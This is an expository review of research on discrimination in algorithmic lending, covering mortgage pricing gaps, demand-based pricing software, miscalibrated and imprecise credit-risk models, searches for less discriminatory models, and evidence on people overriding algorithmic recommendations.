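A lender whose software aims for profit may charge some customers more simply because they are likely to accept, even when no employee is involved. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) found in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid higher mortgage rates than others who posed the same risk, which cost them more than $450 million a year in total. On loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the gap was about as large at fintech lenders as at conventional ones. On FHA loans, fintech lenders had smaller gaps than conventional lenders between 2009 and 2015, but in 2018 and 2019 their gaps were smaller only on refinancing.

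### Mortgages on which a guarantor bears the loss

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee these loans against default and set their charge using a grid of credit scores and loan-to-value ratios (the loan as a share of the home's value). To separate price from risk, Bartlett and colleagues looked for racial gaps in interest rates among borrowers with the same guarantee charge.

Gillis (2025), in *“Price Discrimination” Discrimination*, calls this grid crude because borrowers in one cell can differ widely in risk. The crudeness helps researchers, who need to know only what the guarantor charged for, not everything the lender knew about the borrower.

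Lenders keep some risk even on guaranteed loans, but early repayment is unlikely to explain higher rates for minority borrowers. Zhang and Willen (2021) explain in *Do Lenders Still Discriminate?* that Black and Hispanic borrowers are less likely to repay early, which makes their loans more valuable to investors. A lender that considered this would have a reason to charge them less.

Gillis puts the gap in the published study at 2 to 5 basis points. On a $250,000 mortgage, that is $50 to $125 in the first year. Lanning found a much larger gap in car dealers' markups, 21 basis points, but on a $30,000 car loan that comes to only about $63 in the first year. The two gaps cost borrowers similar amounts per year, though a mortgage usually lasts longer.

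### Why the fintech comparison changed

Findings about fintech lenders differed in earlier versions of the study. In a March 2018 draft, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues reported that fintech and face-to-face lenders both charged minority borrowers about 8 basis points more on loans to buy a home. In their 2019 working paper, they put the overall gap at 7.9 basis points for purchases and 3.6 for refinancing, with a total cost of $765 million a year. They also concluded that fintech lenders discriminated 40% less than face-to-face lenders, and took this as a sign that removing personal contact can reduce discrimination.

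The published article doesn't support that conclusion for loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. If the gap is about the same whether or not borrowers meet a loan officer in person, its main cause is probably something both kinds of lender share, such as how they set margins or how their customers choose loans. The 40% figure should no longer be quoted as the study's finding.

Neither version was an experiment. Borrowers choose whether to apply online, and those who do may differ in how carefully they compare offers. A fintech lender with unusually well-informed customers could have a small racial gap even if its pricing formula were no fairer than a bank's.

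The working paper also reported that between 2009 and 2015 lenders rejected 740,000 to 1.3 million minority applications because of discrimination, and that fintech lenders did not discriminate in approvals. But in the later, more detailed records that Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo used, fintech lenders had about twice as many unexplained refusals of Black applicants as other lenders.

Other researchers view fintech pricing more favourably. National Mortgage Professional's *Fintech Mortgage Proven To Reduce Racial Bias In Lending* describes a study from Case Western Reserve University and the American Enterprise Institute that found little or no racial gap in fintech lenders' terms after adjusting for the guarantor's pricing and loan size. Adjusting for loan size is reasonable because processing costs take up a larger share of a small loan. Because the studies disagree, the size of the fintech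 gap remains uncertain.

### Lower fees in exchange for a higher rate

The main objection to the study is that an interest rate is only part of a mortgage's price, since borrowers can accept a higher rate in return for fewer points or a credit towards their costs. Bhutta and Hizmo (2020) argue in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* that firm conclusions about discrimination require data on points, which the early version of the Bartlett study lacked.

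Bhutta and Hizmo studied FHA home-purchase loans from 2014 and 2015. They linked FHA records to mortgage reports that show race and to a pricing platform that records points, which gave them complete prices for about 158,000 loans. Compared with similar White borrowers at the same lender, Black borrowers paid 3.1 basis points more in interest and Hispanic borrowers paid 2.3 more. But Black borrowers paid 0.08 points less upfront, or about $160 on a $200,000 loan, and Hispanic borrowers paid about 0.05 points less.

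Lenders gave each group almost the same trade-off between rates and credits. A Black borrower who accepted an unusually high rate received as large a credit as a White borrower who accepted that rate. Bhutta and Hizmo found no racial gap in other fees either. They concluded that the groups chose different combinations from the same price list, perhaps because some borrowers had less cash, and they kept that conclusion in the published version (Bhutta and Hizmo 2021).

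This is strong evidence that FHA lenders did not routinely use a worse price list for minority borrowers, but the higher rate may still have been a bad choice. On a $200,000 loan, an extra 3.1 basis points cost about $62 a year, which cancels out the $160 saving after roughly two and a half years. The trade therefore suits borrowers who will soon move or refinance, and suits Black and Hispanic borrowers less well on average if they keep their loans longer, as Zhang and Willen's evidence on early repayment implies.

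Lenders also profit when a borrower accepts a higher rate, because an investor pays more for the loan and the lender passes on only part of the extra money to the borrower. For loans at 30 to 40 basis points above the prime mortgage rate, investors paid a premium of about 5.5% of the loan. Borrowers received about 2% as a credit and lenders kept the other 3.5%. The lender's share tended to rise with the rate. Bhutta and Hizmo estimate that a lender therefore earned about $130 more from a Black borrower than from a similar White borrower at the same lender on a typical $175,000 loan. The difference was about $330 when they compared borrowers across lenders, because Black borrowers tended to use more expensive lenders.

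A lender using a price list can thus earn more from people who are short of cash without treating any individual differently. Bhutta and Hizmo do not regard this as discrimination by the lender, but the difference in what lenders earn still has little to do with default. They treat $130 as an upper limit on the difference in profit, because some lenders keep servicing the loans and bear some risk.

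Borrowers also may not have chosen freely, because a loan officer or website could have shown some of them the high-rate option first. Bhutta and Hizmo can't rule this out but doubt it, because the gaps were small and Asian borrowers had the lowest rates and paid the most points. Gillis objects that Bhutta and Hizmo have no direct evidence that borrowers made the choice themselves. Their data only slightly support a shortage of cash as the explanation, since 41% of Black borrowers and 43% of White borrowers had at least three months of payments in reserve.

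### Comparing price lists that nobody can see

According to Zhang and Willen, Bartlett and colleagues adjusted interest rates for points in a November 2019 version of their paper, using a range of typical trade-offs, and still found that minority borrowers paid more. Later they compared the points that borrowers paid at the same interest rate. But Zhang and Willen show that both approaches, and Bhutta and Hizmo's, can give the wrong answer when borrowers with different preferences choose from price lists that the researcher cannot see.

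A small example shows how. Suppose lenders use two price lists, one better than the other.

| Price list | Rate with no points | Rate with a credit of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 4.00% | 4.25% |
| Worse | 4.25% | 4.50% |

Lenders give each list to half of the borrowers in each racial group. All the White borrowers choose to pay no points, and all the Black borrowers take the credit. A researcher who compares people with a 4.25% rate will find White borrowers who received no credit and Black borrowers who received one worth $2,500 on a $250,000 loan. Lenders appear to favour Black borrowers, although they treated the groups identically. The comparison would look the same if lenders had given the worse list to three-quarters of the Black borrowers.

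Zhang and Willen start from the fact that any borrower, whatever their tastes, would prefer a loan with both a lower rate and fewer points. They test whether differences in preferences could explain all the loans that two groups chose if both groups had the same price lists. If not, they calculate the smallest average advantage that one group would gain by switching to the other's lists. The true disadvantage may be larger.

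Zhang and Willen applied this to loans from 2018 and 2019, comparing similar borrowers at the same lender in the same county. On conforming loans, which meet Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's standards, Black borrowers would have accepted a rate at least 1.7 basis points higher, and Hispanic borrowers at least 1.5, to get the lists offered to White borrowers. They detected no difference on FHA loans.

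Their results support Bartlett and colleagues on conforming loans, though with a smaller gap, and Bhutta and Hizmo on FHA loans. Research at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator, shows a similar contrast between loan types. On a $200,000 purchase loan, Black borrowers paid $1,583 more than similar White borrowers if the loan was conventional and $542 more if the FHA insured it, according to National Mortgage Professional's *New HMDA Data Shows Racial Disparities In Mortgage Lending Persist*. These differences include discount points as well as interest, so a preference for lower upfront costs is unlikely to explain them entirely.

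Zhang and Willen found the clearest differences among borrowers with large down payments, who are usually the safest. They suggest that lenders may give White borrowers in this group more discounts during negotiation. If so, part of the gap on conforming loans comes from employees' discretion to grant exceptions to some customers and not others. That explanation fits a conventional lender better than a fully automated one.

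### How software can reproduce a dealer's markup

In the working paper, Bartlett and colleagues suggested two other causes that could operate at any lender. Lenders may charge more where they face little competition, or charge more to borrowers they identify as unlikely to shop around. The published finding that gaps were larger in neighbourhoods with many minority residents fits the first explanation but could also fit the second. The researchers inferred these motives from prices and did not inspect any lender's pricing software.

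A simple example shows how such software could produce a racial gap. Suppose a lender has two kinds of customer who cost it the same. Among customers who compare offers, the chance of accepting a quote falls steadily from 100% with no markup to zero at a markup of 1 percentage point. Among those who don't compare offers, it falls steadily from 100% to zero at 2 points. The lender's expected gain from a quote is the markup, m, multiplied by the chance that the customer accepts it.

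For customers who compare offers, the gain is m × (1 − m), which is highest at a markup of 0.5 points. For the others, it is m × (1 − m/2), which is highest at 1 point. A program that maximises profit will therefore charge customers who don't compare offers twice the markup, even if it predicts default perfectly and lenders do not collude.

Now suppose that 30% of White customers and 50% of Black customers don't compare offers. The average markup is then 0.65 points for White customers and 0.75 for Black customers, a gap of 10 basis points. The program doesn't need data on race to produce this gap. It could estimate who compares offers from past customers' responses to different quotes and facts such as whether an applicant came from a price-comparison website. A car dealer makes the same kind of guess from a conversation, and prejudice may influence that guess, but the program produces the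 gap without prejudice and without anyone judging an individual customer.

Two common limits, a markup cap of 1 point and removing race from the inputs, would leave every price here unchanged. A limit on the objective would work better. If the lender had to charge everyone the same markup, and 80% of its customers were White and 20% Black, its most profitable markup would be about 0.60 points. Customers who don't compare offers would save 0.40 points, but those who do would pay 0.10 points more.

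### Why the extra charge may fall on poorer borrowers

Gillis calls this pattern "price discrimination" discrimination. Economists use "price discrimination" to mean demand-based pricing, whether or not it harms a protected group. In many markets the people who pay most are well off, such as first-class airline passengers. Charging them more can even help poorer customers, because the airline can then offer cheap seats to people who would be priced out if every seat cost the same.

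Gillis argues that the borrowers willing to pay most for credit are often the most vulnerable. People without savings may have to accept an expensive loan because they can't pay cash instead. People who know less about mortgages find it harder to compare combinations of rates, points and fees. Others stop at the first offer because they expect the next lender to refuse them. In the United States, racial minorities are more likely to have little cash and to live where few lenders operate, partly because of earlier redlining. A lender that sets prices by willingness to pay can therefore profit from the effects of past discrimination by others.

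The harm can also grow over time. Higher payments leave a borrower with less money for emergencies, so she is more likely to default. If the lender has sold the loan, it keeps the gain from the high price but bears little of the default risk. A default would also damage her credit record. Her next lender could then charge her more on grounds of risk, without seeing in its data that the first lender's demand-based pricing had contributed to that risk.

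Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen (2023), cited by Gillis, are more optimistic and argue that algorithms will often reduce the risk of race and sex discrimination in consumer markets. This is plausible for a customer who differs from her group's average. A dealer might assume that a Black customer has no other offer, whereas software might detect that she has three and quote her a low price. But if Black customers have fewer offers on average, the same software can still charge them more as a group.

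### What is known about personalised prices today

Gillis wrote in 2025 that little was publicly known about how lenders base prices on demand or how much they will rely on AI to do so. Firms have reason to hide the practice because customers dislike it, and it is easier to hide in credit and insurance than in most other markets. Borrowers and policyholders expect prices to differ with risk, whereas two shoppers who saw different prices for the same microwave would be suspicious.

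Personalized pricing could be very profitable. Shiller (2020), cited by Gillis, estimated that an online seller could raise its profits by 14.55% by basing prices on customers' browsing histories, with some people paying nearly twice as much as others for the same product. Using demographic data alone, including race, would have raised profits by only 0.3%, so a firm barred from using race may lose very little profit. In lending, Ban and Keskin estimated that a method for adjusting prices to each customer's demand could raise an online car lender's expected revenue by 47%. These estimates of what firms could earn do not show that lenders price this way.

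Software can also adjust prices other than interest rates. Gillis notes that a lender can vary its fees according to how closely customers watch them, or change which loans it shows to which customers. An auditor who checks only interest rates would miss both.

A stricter rule would regulate the prices themselves. *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing* (2025) is a theoretical study of a seller with two protected groups of customers that cost the same to serve. The seller may charge individuals different prices, but the distribution of prices must be the same in both groups. For example, if 30% of one group pays a markup of 1 point, then 30% of the other must too.

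In the earlier example, the lender could comply by charging the 1-point markup to 30% of Black customers instead of 50%, and 0.5 points to the rest. The racial gap would disappear, and the lender's expected gain would fall by only about 1.5%. But the lender would have to know and use each customer's race, because some Black customers who don't compare offers would pay less than White customers who behave the same way. That could itself be disparate treatment. Charging everyone the same markup would avoid this problem but reduce the lender's expected gain by about 10%.

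Gillis proposes a more flexible test, which considers how large the disparity is and how legitimate the pricing strategy is. A lender that matches a rival's offer is also using demand-based pricing, because it charges less to people who shop around. A small gap from matching offers would presumably be easier to defend than a large one from using software to target people who misunderstand what a loan will cost them.

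## Errors and unequal data inside risk models

Even if a lender let software make every decision and charged each borrower only for the predicted risk of default, not according to demand, the predictions could be too high or too low for a whole group, or less precise for some groups than for others.

### An audit of a fully automated lender

The online platform that Coots and colleagues audited comes close to this case, because the lender's target return on each loan depends on the loss it expects. Coots and colleagues had all the inputs that the lender used to estimate risk, which outside researchers rarely get. Their main analysis covers 79,251 three-year unsecured personal loans from 2019 and includes each borrower's monthly repayments.

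Coots and colleagues measured profit by the internal rate of return, the annual rate at which the repayments are worth as much today as the money lent. If a lender pays out $1,000 and gets $1,083 back a year later, the rate is 8.3%. They calculated one rate for each group from the combined payments on all its loans, so defaults lowered the rate.

| Borrowers | Average APR | Default rate | Lender's annual return |
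|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19.4% | 10.7% | between 8.3% and 8.8% |
| Hispanic | 20.3% | 12.4% | between 8.3% and 8.8% |
| Asian | 19.1% | 10.6% | between 8.3% and 8.8% |
| Black | 20.2% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| Women | 19.6% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| Men | 19.7% | 11.8% | 8.3% |

Black and Hispanic borrowers paid almost the same average rate, but Black borrowers defaulted more often, so their loans earned less. Men and women also paid almost the same rate, and men defaulted more often. The gaps in profit suggest that Black borrowers and men paid low rates for their level of risk. Black borrowers paid more than White borrowers, but not enough to cover their additional defaults. The extra 0.8 points of return on women's loans come to about $140 over three years on their average loan of $9,400, if the whole difference came from the interest rate.

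### What caused the gaps in profit

Caution does not explain why the lender earned less from Black borrowers and men. A cautious lender would deliberately earn less from these groups only if they were safer than other customers, but the records show that it lost a larger share of the money it lent them and that its average target returns for them were among its highest. If it had predicted their risk correctly, its caution should have made their loans slightly more profitable than others.

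Black borrowers and men might also have been better at turning down expensive offers, so that they took only the cheap ones. To test this, Coots and colleagues used a second set of 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023. They estimated what the lender would have earned if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first asked for, and found similar gaps between groups. This test is weaker than the comparison of actual repayments, because it uses a formula fitted to people who borrowed, and many of these applicants didn't.

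The remaining explanation is miscalibration, a gap between predicted and actual risk for a group. The lender withheld its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained a model on the same inputs, without race or gender. Their model underestimated Black borrowers' risk and slightly overestimated women's, but was about right for men and for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. The lender's model probably makes the same errors. Among borrowers with the same APR, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men.

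A model can make such errors without using race if groups differ in ways that its inputs don't capture. Suppose 80 White and 20 Black borrowers have identical files, but the White borrowers have a 10% risk of default and the Black borrowers 15%, perhaps because fewer of them have relatives who could help in a bad month. A model that doesn't use race will estimate an 11% risk for all 100 people. That is 1 percentage point too high for the White borrowers but 4 points too low for the Black borrowers, because most of the borrowers are White. Coots and colleagues mention differences in family and social support as one of many possible causes, but could not identify the actual one.

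### A correction that the law forbids

When Coots and colleagues added race and gender to their model, its predictions matched actual defaults in every group, but its overall accuracy hardly changed. Researchers often measure accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random borrower who defaults as riskier than a random borrower who repays. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The additions raised the AUC from 0.665 to 0.667, so a developer who checked only the AUC would have little reason to suspect a problem.

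Under the corrected model, approval rates would fall by about 3 percentage points for Black applicants and 0.5 points for men. They would rise by 1.5 points for women and about 1 point for White, Hispanic and Asian applicants. The average APR would rise by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men, but stay about the same for the other groups.

US law does not allow this correction, because it would be disparate treatment. Leaving the error in place may also be illegal, because of its disparate impact on the people who pay too much for their level of risk. The correction also raises a moral objection, because it would charge a Black borrower more than a White borrower with an identical file on the grounds that other Black borrowers had defaulted more often, which is statistical discrimination. A lender could instead look for the missing facts that explain the difference, but nobody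 knows what they are or whether a lender could collect them.

The audit covers a single platform, and another lender's errors could run in the opposite direction. Coots and colleagues cite other research with similar results, including a study in which consumer credit scores underestimated Black borrowers' risk and one in which scores overestimated the risk of women with subprime credit. Errors in inferring race and gender may have made the gaps look smaller than they were. The profit test also covers only prices, not approvals, so a lender that turned away minority applicants at random but charged the rest a fair price would pass.

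### More flexible models

Lenders have increasingly replaced simple formulas with machine learning, which can find more complicated patterns in the same data. Better predictions do not help every group equally. Suppose a simple model gives 100 White and 50 Black applicants with the same credit score a 10% risk of default. A more flexible model also accounts for how debt and income combine, and splits the applicants into a safer set with a 6% risk and a riskier set with an 18% risk.

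| Applicants | Risk in the simple model | Number at 6% | Number at 18% | New average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 White | 10% | 75 | 25 | 9% |
| 50 Black | 10% | 25 | 25 | 12% |

The average across all 150 people is still 10%, but the average for White applicants has fallen and the average for Black applicants has risen. A lender that accepts risks of up to 12% would have approved everyone under the simple model, but now approves 75% of White applicants and 50% of Black applicants. The new model may be entirely correct about each person. The gap opens because a larger share of Black applicants have the combination of debts and income that the simple model missed.

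A flexible model could also widen the gap by inferring an applicant's race from permitted inputs, such as her mix of existing loans. It would then raise the predicted risk of safe Black applicants because of other people's defaults, much as if the lender had entered race directly. In the earlier case, the difference in predicted risk comes from applicants' own circumstances.

In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) compared traditional models with machine learning for predicting defaults on US mortgages. They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning. They attributed most of the resulting differences in interest rates to the machine-learning models' greater flexibility rather than to their ability to infer race. A rule against using race or close substitutes for it would therefore not prevent most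 of these differences.

Evidence from southern Europe is similar. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, tested several models on 20,000 applications to an online lender there. None of the basic models used sensitive characteristics. With a simple logistic regression, the approval rate for a disadvantaged ethnic and economic group was 0.67 times that of other applicants. A neural network raised the AUC from 0.734 to 0.792 but lowered this ratio to 0.58. If the lender approved 60% of other applicants, it would approve about 40% of the disadvantaged group with the simple model and 35% with the neural network.

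Those ratios do not adjust for differences in risk, so a lower ratio could come from either better predictions or worse errors. But risk did not explain the whole gap, even in the simple model. Among creditworthy people, that model was 16.5 percentage points less likely to approve those in the disadvantaged group than the others.

### Thin credit files

A model can predict a group's average risk correctly and still be poor at telling its safe members from its risky ones. This particularly affects people with thin credit files, which contain few loans or a short history.

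*How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted later defaults by US mortgage applicants. The data came from the credit files of 50 million consumers, linked to property records and to a marketing database with details of people's backgrounds. Rejected applicants had no mortgage to default on, so Blattner and Nelson looked at their other debts, such as car loans. The score's AUC, a measure of how well it separates people who default from people who don't, was 7% to 9% lower for minority and low-income applicants than for others.

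Better modelling hardly narrowed this gap. Blattner and Nelson trained separate models for each group, gave disadvantaged groups more weight, and tried machine learning with hundreds of facts from each credit file. About half of the gap came from what the files contained, including how sparse they were, whether they showed past defaults and how many kinds of loan a person had held. Most of the rest involved people with no record of default. Blattner and Nelson suggest that lenders may report defaults differently for different groups, and that default may be harder to predict in some groups than in others.

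The platform audit fits this finding, because adding race and gender corrected the average prediction for each group but provided almost no new information about which individuals would repay.

Imprecise scores can lead lenders to reject safe borrowers. Suppose two groups each have 50 safe applicants, with a 4% risk of default, and 50 risky applicants, with a 20% risk. A lender approves people whose estimated risk is below 10%, and can see only whether each applicant's credit report is strong or weak.

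In the group with detailed files, 45 of the safe applicants and 5 of the risky ones have strong reports. The average risk among those 50 is 5.6%, so the lender approves them. In the group with thin files, 30 of the safe applicants and 20 of the risky ones have strong reports. The average risk among those 50 is 10.4%, so the lender refuses everyone in the group. The two groups are equally creditworthy, but 45 safe applicants from the first get loans and none from the second do. The lender can produce this result without knowing anyone's race, because it can see which files are thin and knows that strong reports in those files are less reliable.

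Imprecision doesn't always reduce approvals. If the lender accepted risks of up to 14%, it would approve all 100 people with thin files, since even those with weak reports have an average risk of 13.6%. Thin files do the most harm where lenders refuse average applicants, so good borrowers must show that they are safer than average.

Blattner and Nelson modeled lenders' decisions to estimate the size of the effect in the mortgage market. They needed to know how risky rejected applicants were, so they used the timing of government examinations of how well banks serve their local communities. Banks lend more readily just before these examinations, and the additional loans provide evidence about applicants who would otherwise narrowly miss approval. Blattner and Nelson estimated that the standard deviation of the random error in credit scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as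 for other applicants.

Equally precise scores would shrink the gap in approval rates by about half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would be for loans worth making that lenders had turned down. These figures come from a simulation that leaves out changes in interest rates, so they are less certain than the measured difference in accuracy.

Thin credit files can also stay thin, because a person who can't borrow can't build a repayment record. *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (Bouyamourn and Tolbert, 2025) models a bank that must keep the chance of a large loss very low. The bank overestimates how much repayments from a minority group vary, so it refuses the group and never collects the data that would correct its mistake. A more expensive lender serves the group instead, even though the group is as creditworthy on average as everyone else.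 In the model, a temporary subsidy solves the problem by covering part of the bank's losses until it has made enough loans to learn the true risk.

Another remedy is to use different data, such as cash-flow records of the money going into and out of a person's bank account. FinRegLab's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* tested models that combined these records with credit files, comparing each model's predictions with what happened on accounts opened in 2018 and 2019. A machine-learning model with both kinds of data predicted best in every subgroup. At most levels of risk, it also had the highest approval rates for most subgroups. According to FinRegLab, lenders could use such models to widen access without increasing defaults. But the gap between groups could remain, since better data may also help people with detailed credit files.

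### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A less discriminatory algorithm is a model that serves the lender's purpose about as well as the existing one but treats groups more equally, usually in its approval rates. A lender can lose a disparate impact case if such a model exists. Two equally accurate models can make opposite predictions about the same person, as *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains, so accuracy alone does not determine who gets a loan.

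Suppose two groups each have 50 applicants, of whom 40 would repay. One model approves all 40 of those applicants in group A but only 30 in group B. Another approves 35 in each group. Neither approves anyone who would default. Both models make ten mistakes in 100 decisions, but only the first has different error rates for the two groups.

Such differences can arise by chance, for example from the random choice of past loans used to train a model. If a lender keeps the first accurate model it trains, its software applies one rule consistently to every applicant, but the choice of rule is arbitrary.

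Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, measured how much a lender could reduce gaps in selection rates by training more models. They used three common methods on public data about mortgages, incomes and employment. For each combination of method and dataset, they drew samples of 3,000 records and trained 5,000 models on each sample, changing only the random elements of training. The models' gaps in selection rates often varied by about 20%, while their accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. After about 60 models, each additional one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent on average.

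A lender doesn't know in advance when the gains will run out, so Hays and colleagues also devised a rule for when to stop. The rule multiplies the largest possible improvement by an upper limit on the chance that the next model will be better than the best so far. After t models, this limit is

1 − ((t − 1)/α + 1)^(−1/(t − 1)),

where α is the accepted chance that the limit will ever prove too low. With α at 5%, the limit after 61 models is about 11%. If the best model so far has a gap of 8 percentage points, the next one can reduce it by at most 8 points, so the expected gain is no more than about 0.9 points. A lender that wanted to continue until the expected gain was below 0.1 points would need to train about 770 models.

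The limit is deliberately cautious. If a lender fixed the number of models in advance, the chance that the 62nd would beat the first 61 would be 1 in 62. But a lender that can stop whenever it likes might stop after an unusually poor run, so it needs a stricter limit. This caution added little expense in the experiment, where computing 770 models would have cost about three cents.

Real credit models use far more data and cost more to train. With more data, retrained models tend to resemble each other more, so lenders may gain less from searching among them than Hays and colleagues did. Part of the best model's apparent advantage can also come from luck in the test data, and that part disappears when the lender uses the model on new applicants.

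Lenders can go further by changing how they train a model. Alcarva gave some past applicants more weight in training, which raised the disadvantaged group's approval ratio to 0.85 and lowered the AUC by 0.011. Another method, adversarial debiasing, penalises a model during training if its outputs reveal group membership. It raised the ratio to 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765, above the simple model's 0.734. Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) report in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that a related method reduced racial disparities in mortgage approvals by 13% without any loss of accuracy. Most of them work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, an advocacy group that developed this use of the method. Samad and colleagues also recommend comparing different types of model before fine-tuning any one, which makes sense given how much Alcarva's simple model and neural network differed.

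### How lenders search in practice

Many lenders do much less. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how US lenders test their models. Most described removing one input at a time and retraining the model. Engineers said this no longer works well for complex models, where several other inputs may carry the same information. A few firms trained thousands of candidates and chose the least discriminatory among those within 1% or 2% of the best performance.

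Lenders hold back because they fear breaking the law in another way. Many don't let their model builders see data on race, or even the results of bias tests. One engineer said model builders were told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. Another firm lets model builders measure bias automatically but limits the number of attempts, in case they work out people's race from the results. Such a limit would prevent them from checking hundreds of candidate models. Some firms avoid the problem by using data on race only to choose between finished models, a practice their lawyers accept.

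Executives usually decide how much performance to give up for a smaller gap, and some accept no loss. A vendor told Black and colleagues that this question was "the source of half of my misery in life". Two other interviewees found the strictness inconsistent, because firms let a model's performance decline by several percent over time before retraining it. According to *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), some courts and regulators ask for an "equally effective" alternative and others for one that is "approximately equally effective", which leaves executives free to choose among accurate models.

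The interviews did not include small lenders, and interviewees may have described their employers' practices too favourably. The interviews also took place before July 2026, when the CFPB's removal of disparate impact from its main lending regulation took effect (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). Several interviewees told Black and colleagues that firms did this work mainly because regulators expected it, so lenders may now search less.

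Even a thorough search can lead a lender to the wrong model if it compares only approval rates. On the platform that Coots and colleagues audited, correcting the risk estimates would lower approvals for Black applicants and raise them for other groups. A search for more equal approvals could therefore favour a model that kept the error. One bank in the interviews compares each group's predicted default rate with its past rate, which would reveal such an error. But the comparison would miss the problem with thin files, because a score can match a group's average risk and still lead the lender to refuse many people who would have repaid.

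## What people do when they may override an algorithm

The lending studies described so far mostly compared people with software, but a common proposal for correcting the errors of risk models is to combine the two. The software recommends a decision, and a person who may have information the software lacks can override it.

Suppose a lender has money for one more loan. Its software estimates one applicant's risk of default at 5% and another's at 15%, and recommends the first. If the loan officer has heard that the first applicant is about to lose his biggest customer, so that his true risk is 25%, she reduces the lender's risk by choosing the second. If she chooses the second because he has a firmer handshake, which is unrelated to default, she discards the software's estimate and raises the risk from 5% to 15%. An override therefore helps when the person has relevant information that the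 software lacks and isn't swayed by irrelevant cues.

### Lenders with a slider

The best evidence in favour of overrides comes from an experiment on trade credit, the credit that firms give their business customers. For *Machine + Man* (2019), Costello, Down and Mehta worked with Credit2B, which scores those customers. Its neural network, introduced in 2017, predicted whether a customer would pay on time, and Credit2B then recommended a credit line. Many lenders limited how far their staff could depart from the recommended line.

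On 30 November 2018, Credit2B gave a randomly chosen half of 428 firms a slider that let staff raise or lower the recommended credit line. Costello and colleagues could not see when staff moved the slider, so they compared the credit each firm gave with the model's recommendation. That difference grew 18% more at firms with the slider than at the others. Total lending did not change. Staff made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, and shifted credit towards customers with lower scores.

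Over the next two months, late payment fell 13% more at the firms with the slider. The gain came from customers that were private companies with no social media accounts. The model had little information about these companies, and suppliers often knew more. One supplier's notes, for example, recorded that a customer had promised to pay because the supplier had been "cool enough to give us 45 day terms". The slider made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private ones with social media accounts.

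The slider made payment worse among customers with many suppliers competing for their business. Staff may have deliberately accepted bad payers to win sales, a goal the credit score didn't account for. Sales orders grew 68% more at firms with the slider than at the others, but the order data cover each firm as a whole, so they don't show whether the extra sales came from these customers.

The experiment followed payments for only two months, and Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. The results may also overstate how much discretion helps in other kinds of lending, because a supplier that deals with a customer every month learns things that a bank's underwriter would not.

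### Managers who hired against a test

Overrides did worse in hiring. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, such as call centre work. The test gave each applicant a colour, from green (best) to red (worst), but managers could still hire those rated red. Chicago Policy Review's *Testing vs. Discretion* reports that workers rated green stayed 11% longer than those with middling scores, and that workers hired with the test stayed 15% longer than those hired without it.

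The firms knew how long a worker stayed only if they had hired her, so nobody could check whether a rejected green applicant would have stayed longer than the red one who got the job. Hoffman and colleagues instead compared managers who had similar applicants to choose from. Managers who overrode the test more often ended up with workers who left sooner, whereas their workers should have stayed longer if the managers had overridden it because they had spotted something useful. In *Who's better at making hiring decisions, job tests or managers* (2015), a press report on an early version of the study, Hoffman suggested that people are overconfident about what they can learn about an applicant.

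Length of service is an imperfect measure of a good hire, because a manager might reasonably prefer a good worker who leaves early to a poor one who stays. The comparison is also an average across managers, so a few may have made good overrides. The 15% gain came while managers were still free to ignore the test, so a recommendation that people sometimes override can be much better than none.

### Bail judges, and outcomes that nobody sees

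In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) estimated how many individual judges made good overrides. They studied 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city who decided whether defendants should wait for trial in jail. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again.

The tool simply added up points for facts such as age and previous convictions. The data cover 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The tool recommended detention in about 16% of cases and release in the rest. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of those to release, or 18% overall.

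When a judge overrides a recommendation to release a defendant and jails him, nobody can observe whether he would have missed court or committed a crime if released. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they refuse. Angelova and colleagues solved it by using the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges almost at random within a shift, so each judge saw similar defendants.

Suppose the tool would release the 80% of defendants with the lowest scores. One judge releases 80% of this low-score group, and 12% of those she releases commit misconduct. Another releases 90% of the group, and 13% of those released commit misconduct. Extending a straight line through these two points gives an estimated misconduct rate of 14% if the whole group were released, as the tool would do. A third judge releases 80% of all her defendants, the same share as the tool, but chooses them herself, and 17%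 of them commit misconduct. Her rate is 3 percentage points higher than the tool's estimated rate.

Holding the release rate fixed separates skill from leniency. A judge who agrees with the tool's ranking of who is risky, but overrides it to release more people, would match the tool exactly in this comparison. The method depends on extending the line correctly, but many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so Angelova and colleagues did not have to extend it far. Other ways of drawing the line gave similar results.

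On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with following the tool at the same release rates. About 90% of judges did worse than the tool. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing people at random, though that figure has a wide margin of error. Of the people the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everybody had been released, so the judges tended to detain people who were less likely to commit misconduct than those they released.

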